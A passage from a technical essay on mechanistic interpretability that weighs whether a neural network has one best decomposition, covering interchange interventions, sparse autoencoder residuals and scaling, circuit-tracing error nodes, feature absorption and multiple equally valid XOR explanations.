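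Li and colleagues address part of this problem by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the boundary between the groups is probably real. They also show that an algorithm can fit a group of inputs perfectly and still misdescribe what the network stores. They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", looked for the final answer at a point partway through the network, and found an IIA of about 78%. The swaps that worked were mostly among inputs where "A and B" is false, so the final answer equals C. The network had stored C at that point, and the researchers had mistaken it for the final answer.

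Another test used DAS to look for a representation of the language spoken in a city, in a model with 8 billion parameters. IIA was 14.3% overall but around 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping the language between two cities that share it shouldn't change anything, so the high scores are weak evidence that the network represents language at that location.

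A monist can still hold that a network has one best decomposition when an algorithm matches it on only some inputs, because a single correct algorithm can do one thing for small numbers and another for large ones. But adding more and more cases eventually produces a lookup table, so the monist needs some limit on how finely an algorithm may divide the inputs. Two different divisions might also satisfy the same limit. The experiments with GPT-2 small don't show whether this happens, because they use a greedy procedure that returns one division and does not search for equally good alternatives.

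### Algorithms that the network carries out roughly

A trained network normally gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so "noise" here means that the output depends on details the algorithm leaves out. If a network carries out the right algorithm imprecisely, the failures should lie close to the decision threshold, be spread over many kinds of input, and persist however well the search goes. The AND network fits part of this description, since all six failures leave $o$ within 0.05 of the threshold. Geiger and colleagues took one training step on a failed intervention, which changed the weights slightly (the 0.45 rose to about 0.50, for example). IIA rose to 100%, and the network's ordinary behaviour stayed the same.

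In larger models, the network's own mistakes lower the score. Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a task that it performed with 85% accuracy. Their algorithm always gives the right answer, so it was unlikely to match Alpaca perfectly. Restricting the test to inputs that Alpaca answered correctly raised the best IIA from 86% to 88%. On 1,000 inputs that it answered wrongly, the best IIA was still 71%, and the pattern of scores across layers and positions closely resembled that of the original test. The researchers infer that Alpaca uses the same mechanism whether it answers correctly or not, and that it sometimes narrowly misses the right answer. They add that an algorithm that also predicted the mistakes could reach 100%.

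An approximate match between network and algorithm is harder for the monist to dismiss than a failed search, because better research would not remove it. If the AND network only roughly computes AND from two separate copies of its inputs, then on a strict reading it does not implement that algorithm. Adding the weights and the threshold to the account could restore an exact match, but the account would then be the arithmetic it was supposed to simplify. The monist can retreat to the claim that one algorithm is closer than any other, but a score for one algorithm alone can't support that comparison.

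### Rival algorithms for one behaviour

If a hypothesis is simply wrong, its score should stay near the baseline at every location and in every run, while some other algorithm for the same behaviour does better. Wu and colleagues tested this on Alpaca with the instruction to say yes only if an amount lies between two prices. They compared four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

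- *Left boundary* has one variable, which records whether the amount is above the lower price.
- *Left and right boundary* adds a second variable for whether the amount is below the upper price.
- *Midpoint distance* computes the point halfway between the prices and checks how far the amount is from it.
- *Bracket identity* stores the two prices together as one interval and compares the amount with that.

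The researchers searched seven layers, at every token from the first digit of the amount onwards. For a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one. The last column below rescales each score so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is Alpaca's task accuracy of 85%. They coloured their charts on a similar scale.

| Algorithm | Best IIA | Baseline (approx.) | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
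| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The value can exceed 1 because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake by the network. Bracket identity's raw score is only 14 points below the two-boundary algorithm's, but its rescaled score is less than halfway from the baseline to the ceiling. The boundary algorithms kept their scores when the researchers changed the prices, added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

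This is the kind of result that a monist hopes for, but it has two gaps. First, the prices appear in the instruction, before the tokens that the researchers searched, so Alpaca might still store the interval at an earlier token. Second, the two leading algorithms are compatible, since the two-variable algorithm includes the other's variable. The simpler one scores higher partly because it is a weaker hypothesis about the network. At the extreme, the trivial algorithm of Pîslar and colleagues would rank first, since it scored 100% at every layer. Ranking algorithms by IIA is therefore informative only when they are about equally strong hypotheses.

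Later comparisons test rival algorithms more directly. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) considers several families of algorithms that a language model might use to predict the next item in a sequence. For each algorithm, the researchers train a probe to read its prediction from eight dimensions of the activations, then patch the same eight dimensions and check whether the output follows that algorithm. The patching is needed because a probe can read information that the network doesn't use.

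Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, chose inputs for which three rival hypotheses about what the network stores predict different words. The network's task is to answer a question about a list. Suppose the original list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source input, Ann is second on the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The experimenters copy the activations at the last token from the source run into the original run. If the network stores the position of the answer, it should now output "jam", the second item on the original list. If it stores the name in the question, it should output "ale". If it stores a pointer to the answer, it should output "pie". If the copied activations have no effect, the answer remains "tea".

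Earlier studies, which mostly used lists of two or three entries, had favoured the positional account. With 20 entries, position alone controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the network relied more on the other two mechanisms. Many of the replies that matched none of the three predictions were close to the position that the swap had indicated, which suggests that the positional signal is blurred in the middle. A model that mixes all three mechanisms predicted the network's distribution over next words with 95% agreement, a different measure from IIA. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

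The positional account fell short because it fitted only some inputs, the network carried it out imprecisely, and it left out two other mechanisms. Li and colleagues later tested it on lists of ten in one of the smaller models. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs of inputs, but IIA was 90% among questions about the first three entries and the last. Each of the three mechanisms had been a candidate for the complete explanation, but a mixture of all three fits better than any one alone. A monist can count that as progress towards a single account. Nobody had shown that the positional account was incomplete until someone tested it on longer lists against alternatives, and the mixture has so far been compared only with alternatives made from its own parts.

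## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm that someone has already written down, usually one variable at a time. Training a sparse dictionary instead produces thousands or millions of candidate parts at once, without starting from an algorithm. These parts should add up to the whole activation, but in practice they don't, and a monist has to explain what is left over.

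### The dictionary and the residual

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list $f$ of mostly zero numbers, and the decoder uses the list to build an approximation $\hat{h}$:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b$$

Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The dictionary's width is its number of latents, usually far more than the number of entries in $h$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

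$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + S(f)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and $S$ penalises using many latents. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has a learned threshold below which it stays at zero, and $S$ is proportional to the number of active latents. A TopK SAE doesn't need $S$, because it keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

The residual is the difference $e = h - \hat{h}$. It is unrelated to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output, although most of the SAEs discussed here reconstruct the residual stream. Researchers usually summarise the residual by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

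$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathbb{E}[h]\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average activation gives an FVU of 1.

A dictionary can have the right directions and still leave a residual. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), the two latents point along the two axes, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time ($k = 1$). The SAE keeps the 3 and drops the 1, which loses 10% of the squared length. Part of any residual therefore comes from the sparsity the researcher imposed.

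A dictionary can also fit perfectly and explain nothing, like the full arithmetic trace. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct everything by giving each tiny region of activation space its own latent. Such a dictionary would have no structure, so FVU is useful only for comparing dictionaries of similar width and sparsity.

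### Does the error stop falling?

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and on models from the GPT-4 family, up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 itself. Error fell as a power law in the number of latents, but the fit was substantially better with a constant added. For GPT-4, with $n$ latents of which $k$ are active, their fitted law for the normalised error works out as:

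$$0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The second term does not contain $n$, so according to this fit, increasing the width would never remove it. It is about 0.20 with $k = 32$ active latents and 0.17 with $k = 256$. Since it changes with $k$, it can't simply be the fraction of GPT-4's activations that has no explanation.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same shape in a smaller model that anyone can download. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope, an open collection, with about 60 active latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The fitted curve is:

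$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

| Latents | Part that falls with width | FVU on the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.22 |
| 1,073,741,824 (extrapolated) | 0.004 | 0.19 |

The predicted error has a part that falls as latents are added and a part that stays constant. Halving the first part takes about nine times as many latents. At a million latents, the constant part makes up 85% of the predicted error.

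An FVU of 0.186 is where the curve would level off if it kept its shape far beyond the widths measured. No SAE in the collection has that FVU at this sparsity, and small differences in the data change the estimate a lot. A plain power law through the curve's values at 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents would give 0.26 instead of 0.25 at 131,072 latents. At a billion latents it would give 0.12 instead of 0.19, and it would keep falling towards zero. Adding the constant does improve the fit, so the plain power law is probably the worse description, but the two curves differ by only about 0.01 in the middle of the measured range.

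The constant also comes from one way of building dictionaries, and it could change with the sparsity, the encoder or the training text. No theorem supports it either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the known lower bounds on interference between overlapping features concern linear readouts, whereas an SAE's encoder is nonlinear and the residual is an error in the activation itself. The structureless dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe would have no error, so 0.186 can't be a lower bound for every possible dictionary.

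Gao and colleagues suggest that the curve might bend because activations contain some unstructured noise. To see the effect of noise, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data of the same dimension. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, error on the random data fell with an exponent of roughly −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. Halving the error takes 14 times as many latents with an exponent of −0.26 and 33 million times as many with −0.04, so the error on a noise component would look constant over any practical range of dictionary sizes.

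This control shows that noise would produce the bend, but other things might too. "Noise" is also an odd word for something a network computes deterministically from its input. A component can look random when fitted with a sparse dictionary and still carry information that later layers use.

### What the residual contains

Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. The residual then has three sources:

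$$e = \text{features not yet learned} + \text{dense component} + \text{errors the SAE introduces}$$

The introduced errors are mistakes about features that the dictionary already has, such as a latent with the right direction but the wrong strength.

Unlearned features certainly exist. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts an example from Templeton and colleagues' 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but a dictionary with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of those latents ever became active. In their own experiments, up to 90% of latents stopped activating when they took no steps to prevent it, and 7% did in their largest SAE.

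Engels and colleagues tried to predict the residual from the activation with a linear map, to estimate how much of the residual consists of missing features. Suppose an activation is the sum of two features at right angles and the dictionary contains only the first. The residual is then the second feature, and a linear map can recover it exactly by projecting the activation onto the missing direction. When a latent falls just below its threshold, the resulting error is a nonlinear function of the activation, so a linear map predicts it less well.

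They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The held-out $R^2$, the share of variance the prediction explains, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across the SAEs. It was lower for wider dictionaries, as expected if they learn features that narrower ones miss. But these scores average $R^2$ over the entries of the vector, which differ in variance, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the residual's total variance is predictable.

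The size of the residual was easier to predict than its direction. A linear probe for its squared length had an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95. This also fits the idea that the residual contains features the dictionary missed. Suppose there are two missing features at right angles, and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength, 2 for the first and 3 for the second. The squared length is then 4 if only the first is present, 9 if only the second is, and 13 if both are, so a linear probe can predict it exactly by adding 4 for the first and 9 for the second. Real features vary in strength and overlap, so the prediction is only approximate.

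Engels and colleagues subtract the linear prediction from the residual and call the remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, this error's share of the activation's variance stayed roughly constant as dictionaries got wider at the same sparsity. Nearly all the improvement from extra latents came from shrinking the linearly predictable part of the residual. At other layers, the nonlinear error shrank somewhat with width, although fewer measurements were taken there.

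The remainder also seems harder to break into features. Engels and colleagues took a dictionary with 16,384 latents, whose residual split about equally between the two parts, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the remainder left an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on the linearly predictable part. The remainder SAE's latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable, as judged by whether a language model could predict from a description when a latent would fire.

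These differences are modest, and 0.54 is itself a poor result. A second dictionary explained only 46% of the predictable part, and it should have explained more if that part consisted only of ordinary features that the first dictionary had no room for. The researchers hypothesize that the predictable part contains both missing features and the dense component, while the remainder is mostly errors that the SAE introduces.

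They tested that hypothesis on artificial activations built from an SAE's output, so they knew each activation's parts. They masked some latents to imitate missing features, added noise to the activation to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the reconstruction to imitate introduced errors. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activation, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstruction. But the method failed on sums of random directions, even without added noise. It therefore works only if real features are arranged somewhat like SAE latents, which is partly what researchers want to find out.

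If the remainder consisted mostly of encoding mistakes, a better encoder should shrink it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions fixed and used gradient pursuit, a slower search, to choose which latents to activate and how strongly. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the remainder hardly changed. The encoder therefore caused some of the residual but, judging by this search, apparently not most of the remainder.

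Later work supports the idea that part of the residual is structure an SAE could still learn. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, again at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope ones at every sparsity level, and a linear map predicted less of their residual. A dictionary that doesn't have to cover poetry or computer code can use more of its features for medical topics such as infectious diseases. This doesn't show that a general dictionary could fit as well, since narrowing the text also reduces the number of features to learn.

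Other researchers have found features whose shape does not suit a dictionary of directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, describes models that represent days of the week on a circle and the number of characters in a line along a curve. A sparse dictionary covers a curve with many latents, each active on a short stretch. According to the survey, curvature alone does not prove that some error will always remain, because more latents can cover the curve more finely. The survey treats the origin of the constant as unresolved.

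### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

Engels and colleagues also review a 2024 dispute about how much harm the residual does. Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised the model's loss more than random changes of the same size did, and he called the errors pathological. Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, instead compared the SAE errors with errors of the same size in the direction from one real activation to another, and the SAE errors no longer seemed unusual.

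Most directions in a high-dimensional space probably matter little to the network. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 100 of them, and later layers read ten of those 100. A random error has on average 1% of its squared length in the ten dimensions that matter, while a random error confined to the 100 has 10%. SAE errors might therefore look unusually harmful only because the random errors they are compared with fall mostly in directions that matter little.

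Under the better comparison, the residual doesn't look pathological, but it still matters. The comparison implies that dropping the residual does about as much damage as pushing the activation the same distance towards that of an unrelated input.

### What the network loses without the residual

The most direct test of what a sparse dictionary misses is to run the network with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the original activation. Gao and colleagues did this in GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent SAE, and the loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

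The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a common scale that compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting the activation to zero. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0, zeroing the activation raises it to 12.0, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The reconstruction causes 1.8% of the increase that zeroing does, so it scores 98.2%. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Both of Gao and colleagues' figures are correct, but the compute figure is more informative about how much the unexplained residual matters.

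Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on the two parts of the residual, the part that a linear map can predict and the remainder. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the remainder matters about as much, for its size, as the predictable part.

Researchers who use dictionaries to trace a computation therefore can't discard the residual. They draw a graph whose nodes are latents and whose edges show how one latent affects another, and they usually add an error node at each site to carry the residual forward. The latents and the error node add up to the original activation, so no information is lost, but nobody has interpreted the error node.

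Marks and colleagues used error nodes in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted their explanatory model and limited how well it could perform. Removing those for the attention layers and the MLP layers, which process each token position separately, did less damage. The circuits relied on these uninterpreted nodes, even though their diagrams emphasize the latents.

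Circuit tracing (Ameisen et al., 2025) uses transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that read an MLP layer's input and predict its output. They approximate a computation instead of reconstructing a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. For a given prompt, the method keeps the original attention patterns and adds error nodes to correct the transcoder's errors, so the resulting graph reproduces the network's output exactly. The error nodes guarantee this match for any transcoder, so it is not evidence of faithfulness.

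The replacement score measures how much of the graph avoids the error nodes. It is the share of all paths from the input tokens to the output, weighted by strength, that pass only through latents. In an 18-layer model, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders of the same total size. Even in the better graph, 39% of the paths by weight run through at least one error node.

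The cross-layer graph improved mainly because its paths are shorter. Their average length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, while the completeness score, which counts single steps instead of whole paths, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. As a rough check, if completeness is the chance that one step avoids an error node, then the chance that a whole path does is about $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ before and $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ after, close to the two replacement scores. With a completeness of 0.80 and the old path length, the score would have been about 0.44.

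A shorter path is not necessarily more faithful. A single latent that spans five layers describes a feature well if the network passes the feature through all five unchanged. But if each layer changes the feature, the latent skips steps that the network really performs, and skipping them raises the replacement score.

### Variance and causal effect

FVU weights all variance equally, even though variance in some directions affects a network's output more than variance in others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which the direction with the most variance at one site had no functional effect after the first token of the text. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for that direction, while a dictionary trained to preserve the network's output used two.

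A result from July 2026 shows the reverse, a small component with a large effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which looks for directions that make a model likely to say a particular word now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute how a small change in the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at token $t$ would change the final layer at that token and later ones, and average over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

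$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction per word in the vocabulary. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of all weighted sums of a few of these directions, with positive weights.

They then tested what this component does in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To obtain a vector for a concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the vector into its best approximation from 16 J-space directions and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance.

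Next, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. During the run, they tried to replace the chosen sport with another by swapping either the J-space part of the two concept vectors or the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance, did so in 5%. Using the word directions themselves did so in 88%. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

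Before the swaps, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, so the 59% and 5% compare effects per unit of length. In the original vector, the larger part is nearly four times as long as the J-space part, and in principle that extra length could make up for its weaker effect per unit. A second experiment makes this unlikely. The researchers injected each part into the prompt and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. The larger part produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

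The other limitation is harder to remove. The Jacobian lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, and both experiments measure that output, so the J-space has some built-in advantage. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the J-space isn't involved in most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning. The other 93% presumably does a lot that this test doesn't measure.

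The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of total activation variance in the layers the researchers studied, so an SAE could leave a component of that size entirely in its residual and still have an FVU below 0.186, where the Gemma curve levels off. It is unknown whether actual dictionaries miss the J-space. The researchers compared the directions of SAE latents with it, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this doesn't test whether reconstructions preserve the J-space part of an activation.

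### Three measures without a common scale

Researchers often use "dark matter" for whatever their dictionaries fail to explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* separates three quantities that go by that name. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the second is the replacement score, which concerns paths through a graph, and the third is the number of prompts for which researchers find the resulting explanation satisfying. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this figure is difficult to quantify precisely.

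| Model | What the measure divides up | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Variance of activations | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Variance of activations | 22–31% |
| 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder | Weighted paths from input to output | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts, by the researchers' judgement | About 75% |

Each kind of measure has a different denominator, so these percentages don't show that Haiku is harder to explain than Gemma. Converting one kind into another would require further facts about the network. Suppose an activation has two independent components, A with a variance of 9 and B with a variance of 1, and the output depends only on B. A dictionary that captures only A has an FVU of 0.1, but everything that affects the output runs through its error node. A dictionary that captures only B has an FVU of 0.9, but nothing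 that affects the output runs through its error node. A person might find either explanation satisfying, or neither.

In this example, the monist can prefer the paths, because A makes no difference to anything the network does. The choice is harder in real cases, where the J-space matters more for reporting and reasoning, and the rest seems to matter more for grammar and fluency. To rank a dictionary that captures the J-space against one that captures the rest, the monist has to decide which behaviour counts for more.

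### When a residual threatens monism

Features that a dictionary hasn't yet learned don't count against monism. If the network has a feature for every London borough, the monist's correct decomposition includes them all, and a dictionary with 60% of them is merely incomplete. Errors in the strength of a latent don't count against monism either, because they are faults in the encoder and not in the list of parts. In both cases the monist can predict that the residual should shrink as dictionaries get wider, their training text gets more specialised or their encoders improve. The linearly predictable part of the residual has mostly done so.

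A curved feature is a bigger problem for SAEs, but not for monism. If a network stores the days of the week on a circle, then the correct part is the circle, and a dictionary of separate directions has the wrong kind of part. This counts against the view that the one correct decomposition is a list of directions, but a monist need not hold that view.

Suppose instead that some of the residual is dense and nothing later in the network depends on that part. The monist can leave it out, since an explanation should omit what makes no difference. But few components of a trained network will have exactly zero effect, so somebody has to decide how small an effect is negligible. The monist's standard of correctness then depends on a threshold that the network doesn't determine.

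The serious threat to the idea of one best decomposition is a dense component that the network uses but that has no preferred division into parts. For example, if the component's activations were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, they would look the same after any rotation, so they would give no reason to prefer one set of axes. The later weights might still provide a reason, for instance if a later layer depends on only one of the directions. But if later layers also treated all the directions alike, many incompatible lists of features would describe the component equally well, and a wider dictionary or better encoder would not help to choose between them.

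The monist could reply that the whole component is then a single part, with no finer structure to find. That would preserve uniqueness but explain very little about a component that might hold a tenth or more of the variance. Nobody has shown that any network contains such a component. Engels and colleagues' remainder is the obvious candidate, because it stays roughly constant with width in the middle layers and affects the loss in proportion to its size. But they define it only as whatever a linear map fails to predict, so it could be a mixture of encoding errors, curved features and missing features that overlap too much for a linear map to separate.

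## Decompositions that fit equally well but divide the network differently

Two dictionaries can divide a network's activations into different features even when both reconstruct those activations exactly. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A is for Absorption* for pairs of features where the narrower one never occurs without the broader one, such as "is the word *short*" and "starts with S".

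### A tie that sparsity breaks the wrong way

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by the direction $w_1$ and "is the word *short*" by $w_2$. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation $h$ is $w_1$ on a word like "sand", $w_1 + w_2$ on "short", and 0 on words that don't start with S. An SAE with two latents can encode and rebuild these activations as follows, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\delta$ is any number from 0 to 1:

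$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w_1 - \delta w_2)\cdot h\big), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot h)$$

$$\hat{h} = f_1\,w_1 + f_2\,(w_2 + \delta w_1)$$

On "sand", $f_1$ is 1 and $f_2$ is 0, so the reconstruction is $w_1$. On "short", $f_1$ is $1 - \delta$ and $f_2$ is 1, so the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)w_1 + w_2 + \delta w_1 = w_1 + w_2$. Both reconstructions are exact for any $\delta$. With $\delta = 0$, each latent corresponds to one feature. With $\delta = 1$, the first latent represents "starts with S but isn't *short*", and the second latent's direction includes $w_1$, the direction for the initial letter.

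All these dictionaries have an FVU of 0, so the sparsity penalty decides between them. Let the penalty be the sum of the latents' activations, and suppose that the first feature occurs alone with probability 0.3 and both occur together with probability 0.2. The expected penalty is then:

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.7 - 0.2\,\delta$$

The penalty falls from 0.7 at $\delta = 0$ to 0.5 at $\delta = 1$, so training favours the dictionary whose latents don't match the features that generated the data. The proof lets the second decoder column grow longer than 1, which many SAEs don't allow. If the columns were kept at length 1, the penalty would still fall, but only to about 0.58.

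Chanin and colleagues saw the same behavior in SAEs they trained on artificial data. When four perpendicular features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed version. Absorption was milder when the narrower feature occurred with the broader one 95% of the time.

These dictionaries conflict only as claims about which quantities the network itself uses. On this data, the activations of one determine those of the other, because moving from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$ only subtracts $f_2$ from $f_1$. They therefore describe the same state, like the tilted and straightened coordinates of the small AND network. An activation of $w_2$ alone would distinguish them, since the absorbed dictionary would wrongly reconstruct it as $w_1 + w_2$, but no input produces that activation. Whether it should count depends on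 which interventions we choose.

The monist's best reply is to check what later layers use. Chanin and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responded to most words starting with S but not to "short", and a second latent responded to "short". The second latent's direction was about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

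So the model gets the first letter of "short" from the same direction that marks other words starting with S. This fact about the network favours the dictionary with $\delta = 0$. But the researchers located the direction with a probe trained on labelled first letters, so they knew in advance which feature to look for. The SAE's training objective would have led them to the opposite choice. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

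### Thousands of perfect explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched small XOR networks in two ways. The circuit-first search lists every subnetwork that computes XOR by itself, then every consistent reading of its neurons, such as readings A and B. The algorithm-first search starts with a formula for XOR and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. It accepts a mapping only if its IIA is 1.

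In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the circuit-first search found 85 subnetworks with an average of 536 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total. All the results of each search have the maximum score by that search's own standard.

The counts overstate the disagreement. For a second network, the paper lists every formula and mapping that passed the algorithm-first test: four of the 56 formulas tried, with 12 mappings between them. Two of the formulas are:

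- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

These two formulas are the same except that true and false are swapped in the intermediate steps, and the listed mappings place them on the same neurons. The other two formulas form a similar pair. If such swaps don't count as differences, as in the circuit-first search, the four formulas reduce to two and the 12 mappings to six.

There are still six decompositions rather than one. Some differ only in whether the first or third neuron of the first layer carries "A or B." If both neurons carry that value, a monist can accept both placements as copies. Setting placement aside leaves two formulas, and the difference between them is harder to dismiss. One computes XOR by combining "A or B" with "not (A and B)." The other computes XOR and then combines the result with "A or B" again, which changes nothing on an ordinary run.

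Méloux and colleagues also varied the networks and their training to see whether the surplus would disappear:

| Change | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| More gates learned at once, up to four | Fewer | Fewer |
| Training continued to a lower loss | No further change once loss was below 0.1 | Slightly fewer algorithms at very low loss |
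| Noise added to training inputs | Average rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Some inputs made more common than others | More | No significant change |

In the experiment on width, fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either. The researchers also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it has one more node than an entirely different one.

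The result for several gates is the most encouraging one for those who think a network has one best decomposition. A network that learns only XOR has spare neurons, which allow many equivalent decompositions. A language model has to use each neuron for much more, so it may allow fewer. But the decline in the number of equivalent decompositions was no longer significant beyond four gates, and language models are also far wider than these networks. The experiments vary width and workload separately, so they don't show which would matter more in a large model.

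The only test on a larger network used images of handwritten zeros and ones. The network's last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced the output. This count overstates the evidence of conflict between them, because adding a connection that makes no difference to a working subnetwork produces another working subnetwork. Some of the 3,209 may therefore share the same essential parts.

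### Wider dictionaries

Researchers can train several dictionaries for a language model and compare them, though they can't enumerate every possible one. Dictionary width is an obvious thing to vary, since the network doesn't determine it. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 small SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They used a method they call stitching, which moves latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measures whether reconstruction improves.

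To decide which latents to move, they compared decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Adding a latent from the wider SAE usually improved reconstruction if its similarity to every latent in the narrower one was below 0.7. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 latents had nothing similar. Latents with a similarity above 0.7 mostly repeated information that the narrower SAE already had, so adding them made reconstruction worse, and they had to replace the similar latents instead.

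The new latents show only that the narrower SAE was incomplete, which is compatible with the network having one best decomposition. The replacements matter more, because some of them resembled several of the narrower SAE's latents. This suggests that the wider SAE combined features as well as adding missing ones.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. The larger dictionary is sparser on every input, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. The same incentive towards sparsity produces absorption.

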